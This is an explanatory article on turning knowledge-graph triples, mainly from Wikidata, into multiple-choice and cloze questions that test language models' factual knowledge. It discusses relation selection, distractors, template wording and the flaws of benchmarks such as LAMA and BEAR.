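# Making multiple-choice factual questions from knowledge graphs to test language models

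## How a stored fact becomes a test question

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Uganda, capital, Kampala). Researchers use triples to test which facts a language model has learned. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict words. Nobody enters facts into it one at a time, so it has no list of facts that a researcher could read. A knowledge graph provides a list of millions of facts with the answers attached. A researcher can turn each fact into a question, put it to the model and count the correct replies.

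*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) explains how triples form a graph. Each person, place or thing (an entity) is a point, and each triple is an arrow from its subject to its object, labelled with the relation, the kind of link between them. The paper breaks one sentence about the actor Leonard Nimoy into five triples, including (Leonard Nimoy, played, Spock) and (Spock, character in, Star Trek). These two arrows meet at Spock because he appears in both triples.

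Most of the knowledge-graph tests for language models draw on Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikidata has more than 120 million entities and that volunteers and bots make between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute, some of which correct errors and some of which are vandalism. DBpedia is an older graph, built by software that extracts facts from Wikipedia, largely from the boxes of key data beside the articles. Wikidata gives each entity and each relation a code (Uruguay is Q77, "capital" is P36) to distinguish things that have the same name. Writing a question requires replacing these codes with names.

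### How many answers a relation allows

Relations differ in how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects can share an object. "Capital" is normally one-to-one, since a country has one capital and a city is the capital of one country. "Place of birth" is many-to-one, since each person has one birthplace but many people can be born in the same city. "Shares a border with" is many-to-many. The number of objects per subject matters most for question writing. A relation is single-valued if each subject has exactly one object, and multi-valued if a subject can have several.

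A question can have one right answer or several, depending on the fact it comes from. A question about Uganda's capital has one right answer, Kampala. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but Hawaii and the United States are also correct, so a relation with one object per person can still have several true answers at different levels of detail. Germany has nine neighbours, so a question that asks for "the" country on its border has nine right answers.

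### Building one item

Test makers call a finished question, with its options and its marked answer, an item. Uganda's takes five steps, and each involves a decision.

1. Pick the triple. Somebody has to judge whether (Uganda, capital, Kampala) has one answer that an informed reader would accept, and then which end of it to hide. Hiding the object asks for Uganda's capital. Hiding the subject would work too in this case, but it fails for birthplaces, because a great many people come from Honolulu.
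2. Fill the template. A template is a sentence or question with blanks, such as "What is the capital of [X]?" Putting "Uganda" in the blank gives the verbalisation, the natural-language form of the triple. The decision is about wording, including which of an entity's names to use.
3. Set the key, which is the option that the test makers mark as correct. Here it is Kampala. The decision is what counts as correct and how precise the answer should be.
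4. Add distractors, the options that the test makers mark as wrong. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, use Thimphu, Buenos Aires and Bandar Seri Begawan, the capitals of Bhutan, Argentina and Brunei. Swapping one of them in produces a corrupted triple, such as (Uganda, capital, Thimphu), which is meant to be false. The decision is where the wrong answers come from and how tempting to make them. Nairobi would be harder to rule out than Buenos Aires, and Entebbe, the seat of Uganda's colonial government, perhaps harder still.
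5. Shuffle the options. If the key always came first, a model with a habit of choosing the first option would get full marks. The decision is how to vary the order.

The result looks like this:

> What is the capital of Uganda?
>
> A. Thimphu
> B. Kampala
> C. Buenos Aires
> D. Bandar Seri Begawan

The key is B, and a model that guesses blindly will hit it one time in four.

The same steps cause problems with the other two facts. For Obama, the test makers must choose between Honolulu and Hawaii in the third step and keep the other out of the distractors. For Germany, they can pick Poland as the key, but they then need to know the eight other bordering countries so that none is used as a wrong answer.

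The first step also loses information. Wikidata lets editors attach qualifiers to a statement, such as the years when it was true. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) counts 1,624,567,397 statements at the start of 2025, about a fifth of them with qualifiers. A bare triple leaves out the qualifiers, so a fact about who leads a government can end up in the test without its dates.

### One template for each relation

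Test makers write one template for each relation and let a program fill it for every triple that uses that relation, because a knowledge graph has far more triples than relations. OpenLink Software, in *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025), counted 12,783 distinct relations in a copy of Wikidata. With 1.6 billion statements, that averages about 127,000 statements per relation. The average has grown from about 40,000 in 2015, based on the 1,632 relations and 66 million facts that Nickel and colleagues list.

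Tests use a small part of this, but they still get many questions from few templates. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wrote 41 templates by hand for their Wikidata questions and produced 34,039 test sentences from them. The templates can be read in a few minutes, while reading all the sentences at ten seconds each would take more than two working weeks.

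A clumsy template spoils every question made from it, about 830 on average in that set. Even a good template produces a bad question if the triple is wrong. Checking the wording of "What is the capital of [X]?" doesn't show whether the graph has the right city for Uganda. Some relations are also too loose for any template. Wiland and colleagues dropped Wikidata's "country" partly for this reason, since it links events, ships, websites and technical standards to a country.

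### Facts that the graph does not hold

Distractors have to be false, but a knowledge graph of this kind does not store false statements. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the graph is false, so if no triple links Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*, he was not in it. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. Nickel and colleagues consider the open-world assumption the justified one because graphs are very incomplete. For example, Freebase, a large graph that Google later closed, had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it, although its rules made that entry mandatory. Yet choosing a distractor because the graph does not list it as an answer relies on the closed-world assumption. If the graph lists only eight of Germany's nine neighbours, the ninth could be used as a distractor even though it is a correct answer.

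### From quizzes to ranked options

In the 2010s, these questions were meant for people. *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs* (Seyler, Yahya and Berberich, 2016) describes a system that wrote quiz questions from YAGO, a graph that software compiles from Wikipedia and the lexical database WordNet. The questions were meant for teaching, screening online workers and keeping out bots. The system first chose an entity within a topic as the answer, such as Barack Obama among US presidents, then gathered facts until a query to the graph returned only him. Templates turned the query into a question, such as "This president from Illinois won a Grammy," and the system added distractors for multiple-choice quizzes. It excluded facts that revealed the answer, such as Obama's marriage to Michelle Obama, who shares his surname.

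Seyler and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions with a classifier trained on clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* They also wanted each question to have exactly one correct answer, so that nobody could dispute the marking. Their method ensures that the graph contains only one correct answer, but if the graph is incomplete, other answers may also be correct, so the method again relies on the closed-world assumption.

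Petroni and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. Their test, LAMA (for "language model analysis"), gives the model a sentence with a gap, like "Dante was born in ___", instead of a set of options. The model ranks about 21,000 words by how well they fit. Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the right word ranked first. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 and the best of the six they tried, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. The average was 74.5% for one-to-one relations, 34.2% for many-to-one and 24.3% for many-to-many. These scores are of historical interest only. Petroni and colleagues called such results a lower bound, because with one template per relation a model could miss a fact that it would get right with another wording.

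LAMA became the standard test of its kind, and its faults influenced later tests. The most restrictive fault was that every answer had to be a single token. Tokens are the units in which a model reads text, sometimes whole words and sometimes fragments, and each model has its own set. Wiland and colleagues note that "Togo" is one token in one version of BERT and two in another. They found that a single-token rule would exclude 32% or 27% of the names of 194 UN member states for BERT, depending on the version, and 88% for RoBERTa, a related model. Petroni and colleagues chose the rule because longer answers introduce extra settings that make it less clear what the test measures. But a test that compares several models can then use only answers that are a single token in all of them, which excludes names such as Bandar Seri Begawan.

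LAMA also accepted only one answer per question. For "Germany shares a border with ___", the accepted answer was Poland, and Denmark counted as an error, according to Wiland and colleagues. Petroni and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by removing other valid answers from the ranking, but they could remove only answers in their data, and they had sampled at most 1,000 facts per relation. Counts of the affected relations differ. Petroni and colleagues classed 16 of their 41 relations as many-to-many, whereas a 2022 count by Kalo and Fichtel, which Wiland and colleagues reprint, gives 34. A likely explanation is that relations such as "official language" have one object for most subjects but several for a few, which makes them multi-valued under a strict count.

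LAMA's answers were also skewed. When its questions asked which continent a place is on, the answer was Antarctica 72% of the time, because random sampling from Wikidata had picked up many small islands near the Antarctic coast. A model can do well on such questions without knowing anything about the place. In Petroni and colleagues' own results, always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, two thirds of BERT-large's score.

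The last fault is that LAMA suits masked models better than causal ones. Masked models such as BERT learn to fill gaps using the words on both sides, while causal models such as the GPT family predict each word from the words before it. Wiland and colleagues call LAMA unsuitable for causal models. That is slightly too strong, since Petroni and colleagues did run two models that read only from left to right. But the test is hardly fair to such models when the gap falls mid-sentence. In "Paul Toungui is a ___ by profession", they have to fill the gap having seen only "Paul Toungui is a".

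Wiland and colleagues returned to multiple-choice options with BEAR, a test of 7,731 items on 60 Wikidata relations. They chose the facts so that each item has one correct answer and no answer is correct for too many of a relation's items. The model receives a complete sentence for each option, such as "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu." and "The capital of Uganda is Kampala." It gets the item right if it assigns the highest probability to the sentence with the correct answer.

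Answers can now be of any length, and the same test works for masked and causal models. The options don't need shuffling either, since the model scores each sentence separately. But the test again needs wrong answers. LAMA needed none, because the right word competed with the rest of the vocabulary. BEAR's many-to-one relations have about 23 possible answers each on average, so a typical item needs some 22 distractors, all of which must be false.

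## Choosing facts that have one defensible answer

Test makers can be surest that an option is false when the question has only one right answer. They choose relations before facts because a relation that works for one subject usually works for thousands. A good relation passes five tests. Uganda's capital passes all five, while Obama's birthplace and Germany's neighbours each fail at least one.

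### Five tests for a relation

Each subject should have exactly one object for the chosen relation, which rules out "shares a border with" and "child". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, left "child" out of their set of facts because a parent can have several children. Disputed facts can also have more than one defensible answer. Wikidata puts Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that China and the Philippines also claim it.

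The answer should also stay true. Wiland and colleagues rejected "residence" because people move, so models trained at about the date of the Wikidata copy would have an unfair advantage. Companies also move their headquarters. About three quarters of the headquarters facts that Li took from Wikidata were out of date. The entry for Roku, a streaming company, still listed Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019.

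The graph must also list every object. Wiland and colleagues dropped "made from material" because Wikidata often names only the main components of a thing.

The answer should have one level of detail. "Place of birth" doesn't meet this requirement, because Honolulu, Hawaii and the United States are all correct for Obama. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) reject it for that reason in *Inside-Out*, along with other relations that ask for a location. A multiple-choice test can still use such a relation if all the options have the same level of detail. In the examples that Wiland and colleagues give from BEAR, the options for a person's birthplace are countries, so only the United States would be correct for Obama.

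Finally, a property's subjects should all be of one type, and so should its objects. In Wikidata, the subjects of "country" are of mixed types, and the objects of "head of government" are usually people but sometimes job titles such as "president". Li found that the "creator" of a bronze sculpture is often the foundry that cast it. For example, Wikidata credited Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* to the firm Susse Frères. Subjects also need names that identify them. Dozens of paintings are titled *Madonna and Child*, so the question "Who painted *Madonna and Child*?" has no single answer.

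A small sample is enough to show which relations are weak. Li checked obscure Wikidata facts against other sources on the web, with these results:

| Relation | Facts that passed | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth of a river | 100% | none |
| Founding year | about 95% | Li's program had read the wrong date field |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | disputed territory |
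| Founder | 75% | an organisation in place of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | the foundry in place of the sculptor |
| Screenwriter | 50% | the author of the story in place of the screenwriter |
| Headquarters | 25% | an old address |

The percentages are rough because Li made only about 120 manual checks in all. But the gap between rivers and headquarters is too wide to be sampling error, and it fits the stability test because rivers rarely change course, while companies often move.

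### Counting objects per subject

The first of the five tests is the only one that a program can run on the whole graph. It groups a relation's triples by subject and counts the different objects in each group. The average number of objects per subject is the number of distinct triples divided by the number of distinct subjects. Here is the calculation for three countries, with the true numbers filled in by hand:

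| Relation | Germany | Portugal | Uganda | Average | Subjects with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Official language | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Shares a border with | 9 | 1 | 5 | 15 ÷ 3 = 5.0 | 1 of 3 |

The share of subjects with exactly one object is more useful than the average number of objects per subject, which can hide exceptions. If 98 subjects have one object each and two have ten each, the average is still 1.18. Test makers can also count the objects for each subject, keeping Portugal, whose only neighbour is Spain, and dropping Germany, which has nine neighbours.

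The program counts only the objects that the graph lists, and missing triples can only lower that count. A count of one is therefore weak evidence that a subject has just one object, although a count of nine is good evidence that it has several. Li found a question about who founded the Cinémathèque de Tanger, a cinema in Morocco, that had one person as its answer, although the cinema has three founders.

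A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a subject really has two objects, and that the graph contains each of them with probability *p*, independently of the other. The graph then contains exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which equals *p*(2 − *p*). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the share of these subjects that appear to have a single object, out of those that appear at all:

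> 2(1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *p*)

If the graph contains 90% of the true objects, 18% of subjects with two true objects appear to have only one. That share rises to 46% if the graph contains 70% of the true objects, and to 67% if it contains 50%. These figures are only a guide because they are calculated as if omissions were independent, which is unlikely in practice. Still, a filter for "exactly one object" accepts many of the facts it is meant to exclude, even in a fairly complete graph.

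Wikidata editors can mark one statement as preferred, and "truthy" copies of the data then leave out the others. If a subject and relation have only one object in such a copy, the full data may still contain more.

Two checks help show whether a relation has only one correct answer per subject. The first is to consider what the relation means. A person has one biological father, whatever the graph lists, but a musician can play several instruments. The second is to count the answers the graph lists for the best-known subjects, whose entries tend to be fuller. If famous musicians have three instruments on average and obscure ones have one, the obscure entries are probably incomplete.

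### How BEAR's facts were chosen

Wiland and colleagues began with the 234 relations of KAMEL, a test that Kalo and Fichtel had published in 2022. Two of the researchers went through the list independently, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a decision. They kept 78 relations. They most often dropped one for these reasons:

- Too few of its objects had enough subjects to make a balanced set of answers.
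- Its facts were likely to change.
- Wikidata listed only some of the objects for many of its subjects.
- Its subjects or objects were too varied for a sensible template.

They then took facts for these relations from a copy of Wikidata dated 3 January 2022. They removed every entity without an English name and every subject whose name gives away the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its manufacturer. To find objects of the wrong type, they gave GPT-4 each relation's name, description and list of answers, and asked it to pick out the answers that did not belong to the main category. The researchers decided case by case whether to accept its suggestions, which limited the harm from any mistakes it made.

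Next they balanced the answers, so that each object is the correct answer equally often within a relation. A model then gains nothing by favouring one answer, such as "Antarctica" in LAMA. In a BEAR relation with 23 equally frequent answers, a model that always gives the same one scores 1 in 23, or about 4%, which is no better than blind guessing. Balancing also makes the test less like the world, because a country where thousands of the graph's people were born is the correct answer no more often than one where a few dozen were.

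The researchers also favored entities with Wikipedia pages in many languages, because other texts are more likely to mention them. The resulting set had 40,916 items. Testing BERT-base, a small model from 2018, on this set took almost four and a half hours, so they made a smaller set that takes about 16 minutes.

For the smaller set, they allowed at most 25 answers per many-to-one relation and excluded entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. They aimed for about 150 items per relation, preferring the subjects with the most views, and reviewed the remaining answers by hand. Eighteen relations could not meet these conditions, which left 46 many-to-one relations and 14 one-to-one relations. For each one-to-one relation, they drew up to 60 facts at random. The smaller set has 7,731 items on these 60 relations.

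These steps reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The researchers checked 100 facts from the larger set against other sources and confirmed 96 of them. For about 11% of the answers, another option was also correct, compared with 35% in LAMA.

### Stricter and looser rules since 2025

Gekhman and colleagues were much stricter. They rated the 24 relations in EntityQuestions, an earlier set of questions from Wikidata, on whether the answer is hard to guess and whether it is well defined, meaning that it has a clear type and level of detail. They rejected seven relations as too easy to guess, including "capital", because there are only about 200 capitals. They rejected another twelve as poorly defined, including birthplace, headquarters and founder. The five that passed were manufacturer, record label, author, spouse and child. The researchers left out "child" to save computing time,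 since the answer often depends on knowing who the spouse is. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses the same four relations.

The rule against guessable answers matters less in a multiple-choice test. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 88 different objects in Wikidata for "constellation" and 826,642 for "spouse". A model that has to guess without options is therefore far more likely to be right about a constellation. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time for either relation. There is therefore little reason to exclude questions about capitals from a multiple-choice test, provided that no single capital is the correct answer too often.

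Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, adopted Gekhman and colleagues' criteria but found that they allow ambiguous subjects. The relation "record label", for example, has a well-defined object, but many songs share a title. They therefore used only relations whose subjects are people: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Some ambiguity remains, because people share names too. BEAR contains a question about which country "Ronaldo" represents. The answer key is Brazil, for the Brazilian striker, but Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, assigned 95% of its probability to Portugal, presumably because it associated the name with Cristiano Ronaldo.

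Li distinguishes subjects that share a name by adding a detail to the question, as in "the town of Eliot in York County, Maine". The detail comes from a different field of the Wikidata entry than the answer, so that it does not reveal the answer. This keeps many subjects that a stricter filter would remove.

For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) needed far more facts than any of these studies. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Each fact provides a pair of statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The false object is always another subject's true object. They note that the swapped statement is sure to be false only if the subject has just one object for that relation, so they chose 38 relations that they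 call near one-to-one. They dropped one because they could find a false object for only 758 of its 1,657 subjects. The other 37 provided 1,151,844 statements.

Their list includes relations that don't fit its description. Most of the relations are many-to-one, which does no harm, but the list also includes "speaks the language", "is a citizen of" and "worked in". Many people have several languages, citizenships or places of work, so some of the statements marked false are likely to be true. The list also includes "country", which Wiland and colleagues dropped. Wu and Wei word it as "is located in the country of", which doesn't fit some subjects, such as ships.

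All four of these recent sets include "spouse", although a person's spouse can change and people often have more than one over a lifetime. Wu and Wei give "Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand" as a true statement, but Hudson (the singer Katy Perry) and Brand divorced in 2012. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions with more than one listed answer, but this excludes people who married more than once only if Wikidata lists more than one of their marriages. "Who was the first husband of [X]?" would be a safer question if the graph had the dates to answer it.

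Zhang and colleagues keep a fact if its object is unique or clearly the primary one. For example, their video game relation links each game to its primary developer, which for *Minecraft* is Mojang Studios. A language model proposed the facts, and a program discarded those it could not verify in Wikidata, leaving 432,562 facts on 39 kinds of relation. Accepting a primary object keeps relations that a strict count would reject, but informed people may disagree about which object is primary.

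Other researchers accept that some questions have many answers. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) takes its facts from YAGO, whose current version is a curated part of Wikidata, and includes questions such as "What awards has [S] won?" A multiple-choice test could also keep a question about Germany's neighbours, with one neighbour as the correct option, as long as the test makers had the full list and left the other neighbours out of the options.

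### Names that give the answer away

A fact can pass all five tests and still make a useless question if the subject's name contains the answer. The simplest remedy is to compare the subject's name with the answer. Wu and Wei drop every triple whose subject and object share a word. Wiland and colleagues also use fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two spellings are.

One of the pairs that Wu and Wei print shows the difference. The true statement is "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", and the false one has "Angelo" instead. The pair passed the filter because the apostrophe makes "Genichi" and "Gen'ichi" different words. But a reader who has never heard of Kawakami can still see which statement is true. Fuzzy matching would probably have caught the match.

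Wu and Wei measured how well spelling distinguishes true statements from false ones in their test data. They report the result as an AUROC, which here is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen false statement as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A classifier given one statement at a time reached 0.85 for "given name" and 0.61 for "subclass of". They kept both relations in the test set, so high scores on "given name" in particular are poor evidence of knowledge. Removing that relation would be better, because a person's full name normally includes the given name.

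Comparing spellings misses some clues. Cheang and colleagues exclude "country of citizenship" because a person's name often suggests the country. A filter on shared letters would miss the link between a Japanese surname and Japan. Test makers can weaken such clues by choosing wrong options that fit the name equally well, but they have to notice the clues first, which is one reason to test the finished set for them.

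### What strict selection costs

Strict rules remove whole kinds of knowledge. Wiland and colleagues excluded 156 of KAMEL's 234 relations, and Gekhman and colleagues excluded 20 of 24. The four relations of Cheang and colleagues cover only family ties and dates of birth. Where people live, what things are made of and who owns a company tend to be left out because these facts change or have several answers, so a model could be weak on all of them without its score falling.

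Filtering subjects by popularity changes what the average score means. Well-known subjects are good choices because more texts mention them and more editors correct their entries, but models also answer questions about them much more accurately. When Cheang and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia views, Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, answered 5% of the questions correctly in the least-viewed group and 52% in the most-viewed. The same model would score 47% on a test with nine tenths of its questions from the most-viewed group and one tenth from the least-viewed, and 10% if those proportions were reversed.

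BEAR shows the same pattern. Llama-2-13B scored 66.9% on the smaller set and 42.0% on the larger one, which has no minimum number of page views. Popularity explains only part of the difference, because the larger set also has more options per question, which reduces the score from blind guessing from 4.7% to 2.5%.

Newer models have the same weakness, but on more obscure facts. Li divided 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and gave each tier equal weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 79.5% overall, averaging 95% on the five easier tiers and 40% on the two hardest. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. Still, the model would have looked nearly perfect on a test limited to well-known facts.

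Wu and Wei rank subjects by fame, divide them into ten equal groups and draw from each, up to 30,000 subjects per relation, so that famous subjects don't dominate the sample. They want facts that models of different sizes know to different degrees. This sampling also brings in more obscure entries, where errors in Wikidata are more likely to go unnoticed.

The measure of popularity matters too. BEAR's larger set uses the number of Wikipedia languages that cover a subject, and its smaller set uses page views. Li's results suggest that page views are the better measure. Across 557 Wikidata questions, the number of languages had a correlation of 0.50 with the share of models that knew the answer. For the 78 questions with data on English page views, the correlation with views was 0.77, and the number of languages added nothing once views were taken into account. Zhang and colleagues instead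 count how many facts in their graph point to an entity. Over 35,868 entities, this count had a correlation of only 0.26 with page views, so the two measures would select quite different subjects.

None of these measures shows how well known a particular fact is. For entities with Wikipedia pages in at least 16 languages, Li found that models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Writers mention a famous bridge thousands of times but rarely say when it opened. Requiring a minimum number of page views therefore selects familiar subjects, but some of the facts about them are still obscure, and the share of obscure facts varies by relation. Test makers can make the average score easier to interpret by publishing separate scores for each relation and each level of popularity.

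## Drafting templates with a language model and selecting them by hand

After choosing their relations and facts, test makers can have a language model draft a dozen phrasings of a template in seconds, then select from them by hand. They have to select carefully because a fluent draft can ask about a relation other than the intended one.

### From definition to finished template

The procedure has six steps.

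1. Describe the relation to the model: its definition, the types of its subjects and objects, and a few sample triples. The relation's name alone is often too vague.
2. Ask for several phrasings with blanks for the names.
3. Read the drafts and reject the bad ones.
4. Fill the remaining templates with random triples, because some faults appear only in finished sentences.
5. Check the grammar of those sentences.
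6. Keep more than one template, so that the score does not depend on a single wording.

For "capital", the description might read: "Subjects are countries, objects are cities. Examples: (Uganda, Kampala), (Bhutan, Thimphu), (Argentina, Buenos Aires). Write questions that ask for the object, with [X] for the subject." A model might return drafts like these:

| Draft | Decision |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of [X]? | Keep |
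| Which city is the capital of [X]? | Keep |
| What is the main city of [X]? | Reject: in Australia, many people would answer Sydney |
| In which city does the government of [X] sit? | Reject: in the Netherlands, it sits in The Hague, but the capital is Amsterdam |
| [X] is the capital of which country? | Reject: it asks for the subject |

All five templates are good English, and all but the last give a sensible question about Uganda with the right answer. A selector who tests them only on Uganda would therefore keep two that fail elsewhere.

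Wiland and colleagues used much the same procedure for BEAR. They started from LAMA's templates and had GPT-4 write more. They gave it each relation's name, definition and six subject-object pairs, and asked for three simple statements with the same meaning, using [X] for the subject and [Y] for the object. The prompt also included a worked example, in which the relation "educated at" becomes "[X] studied at [Y]." and two similar sentences. For each relation, the researchers then picked by hand the three templates that best suited its subjects and answers.

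To check grammar, the researchers filled each template with five random pairs and asked GPT-4 whether the sentences were correct. The larger set has three templates for each of its 78 relations, for a total of 234 templates and 1,170 sentences. The check also exposed some problems with the triples. Because GPT-4 was judging sentences built partly from its own drafts, it may have overlooked the kinds of mistake it tends to make. A different model would have been a more independent checker.

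BEAR's method needs statements, while a test that prints its options needs questions. The same procedure produces both, but a statement is harder to get right because it has to fit every possible object's name as well as the subject's, while a question has to fit only the subject's.

### What the selector checks

A template should mean the same as its relation. *DrKGC* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fills gaps in knowledge graphs. An OpenAI model wrote the system's question templates from each relation's name, description and sample triples. One relation, "derivationally related form", links words with a shared root, such as "decide" and "decision". The model wrote "What word or concept leads to [X]?" for it, which a reader would take as a question about causes.

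A template should also put the subject and object in the right order. Wikidata has a relation called "capital", whose subject is the country, and another called "capital of", whose subject is the city. LAMA's template "[X] is the capital of [Y]." suits "capital of", but with "capital" it produces "Uganda is the capital of Kampala." This mistake is easy to see, whereas a reversed template is much harder to spot when both names are of the same type, because "[X] is the father of [Y]" sounds just as plausible with the names swapped.

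A template's wording has to fit every type of subject and object that its relation covers. In *KGQuest*, Nayab, Simoni and colleagues (2025) had a model improve the question "Who is the author of The Division of Labour in Society?", and it inserted "the book" before the title. That is correct for this work, but the relation covers written works in general, so the new template would call a poem or a play a book.

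Names differ in their grammar, so a template can have the wrong article for some of them. Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors*, give the example "[X] is located in the [Y]", which works for Washington and the United States but produces "Tokyo is located in the Japan". Templates can also have the wrong tense. BEAR contains the sentence "Mary Lou Williams works for Duke University", although Williams, a jazz pianist, died in 1981.

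A template should specify the same level of detail as the answer key. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) describes HalluHunter, a program that turns triples into questions. One of the paper's prompts shows a model how to write a template, using a triple that gives Obama's birthplace as Hawaii. The sample question, "Where was [X] born?", doesn't specify that the answer should be a state. "In which US state was [X] born?" would match the key.

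If a question has several correct answers, its wording should not suggest that there is only one. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) describes an earlier version of HalluHunter that generated the question "Who is the child of Donald Trump?", although Trump has five children. The later version uses "a child". For Germany's neighbours, "Which of these countries shares a border with Germany?" is safer than "Which country borders Germany?", because it requires only that one of the options be correct.

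### One relation in three phrasings

BEAR shows how much can depend on a template that passed selection. Its three templates for "capital of" gave these results with BERT-base:

| Template | Correct |
|---|---|
| [X] is the capital of [Y]. | 63% |
| [Y] has its governmental seat in [X]. | 20% |
| [X] serves as the capital of [Y]. | 65% |

Wiland and colleagues report a drop of about 80%, but these percentages work out to a drop of about two thirds. Only the wording of the facts changed.

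The seat of government is not always the capital, so the second template expresses a slightly different relation and should have failed the check on meaning. But Wiland and colleagues point out that this difference cannot explain most of the drop. Only a few countries, such as Bolivia and the Netherlands, have their government outside the capital, whereas BERT lost more than two answers in five. They suggest that BERT handled the phrase badly because its training text, mostly Wikipedia, contained too few styles of writing. The Llama 2 models did not show this drop.

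Word order is another possible cause. In "capital of", the city is the subject and the country is the object, so the options are countries. The second template puts the country at the start, while the other two put it at the end. It therefore differs from the others in meaning, vocabulary and word order, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three. A fairer test of the phrase would add "The governmental seat of [Y] is [X]" and "[X] is the governmental seat of [Y]", which use the same words in different orders.

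BEAR's score is the average over the three templates. BERT averages 49% on this relation, or 64% without the second template. This 15-point difference on one of 60 relations changes the overall score by only about a quarter of a point. Across the 22 models that Wiland and colleagues tested, the standard error of the overall score, calculated from the three templates, was between 0.2 and 1.3 points. One odd template therefore usually has little effect on the overall score, but it can greatly change the score for a single relation. Rankings of models with close overall scores are also uncertain. For example, Mistral-7B scored only 1.5 points below Llama-2-13B, and each score has a standard error of about one point.

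It is better to drop a template because of its meaning than because of its low score. Test makers can decide that "governmental seat" means something else, and drop it, before running any model. If they drop the lowest-scoring template after seeing such a gap, they favour whichever model they looked at.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tried one to five phrasings per fact on 210 facts for which people had already judged whether GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, knew the answer. Their own measure, which checks whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a set of wrong ones, agreed more closely with the human judgements as phrasings were added, up to three, and then stopped improving. Other measures, which score text that the model writes freely, kept improving with more phrasings, probably because the model is then less likely to go off topic every time. Three templates per fact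 is therefore a reasonable number for multiple-choice tests, though the evidence comes from one old model and the agreement was modest even at its best.

### How often templates misfire

The best count of template faults is for *WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024), a much larger collection than BEAR's. It contains about 327,000 updates to Wikidata's facts between January 2021 and February 2023, collected to test methods for changing single facts inside a language model. Those methods work on sentences, so the facts had to be written as sentences.

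The researchers reversed the order used for BEAR's templates. They first had GPT-3.5 write each of about 26,000 facts as a sentence, then processed the sentences into several templates for each of 1,123 relations. For the 2025 paper, Ammar Khodja and colleagues repeated the procedure with 437,954 facts, extending the collection to 1,866 relations. That is 89% of the 2,100 relations in their cleaned copy of Wikidata, and they believe no other template collection covers as many.

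Starting from many real facts gives the model a wide range of subjects and objects for each relation, with about 235 facts per relation on average. However, the templates can take a long time to read. At ten seconds each, a person could read BEAR's 234 templates in about 40 minutes, but five templates for each of 1,866 relations would take 26 hours.

To find out how good these templates were, the researchers took 77 facts and verbalised each one with a randomly chosen template. One of them then looked for errors, as critically as possible, and wrote a corrected version wherever necessary. Of the 77 sentences, 45.5% had at least one minor error. Some had more than one, so the shares below add up to more than that:

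| Fault | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article missing before the subject | 14.3% | "USA" for "the USA" |
| Wrong tense | 14.3% | "Bluetooth is created in Sweden" |
| Article missing before the object | 13.0% | "where president of the United States officially resides" |
| Subject hard to pick out | 5.2% | a long name that blends into the sentence |
| Object hard to pick out | 5.2% | a long film or series title |
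| Misleading wording | 3.9% | "The language used in Nigeria is Koenoem" |
| Noun or adjective treated as a verb | 1.3% | "The language uses in France is French" |

No sentence had a major error, which the researchers defined as missing the subject altogether or being in the wrong language. The sample is small, so the true share with minor errors could be from 35% to 57%, and up to about 5% could have a major error. The result also depends on one person's judgement.

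An error that is "minor" as a fault of language can have larger consequences in a test. Nigeria has 525 native languages, according to the paper, and Koenoem is not the main one, so a question asking for "the language used in Nigeria" would be bad even with perfect grammar. Misleading wording affected only three of the 77 sentences, but it is the fault most likely to make the answer key disputable.

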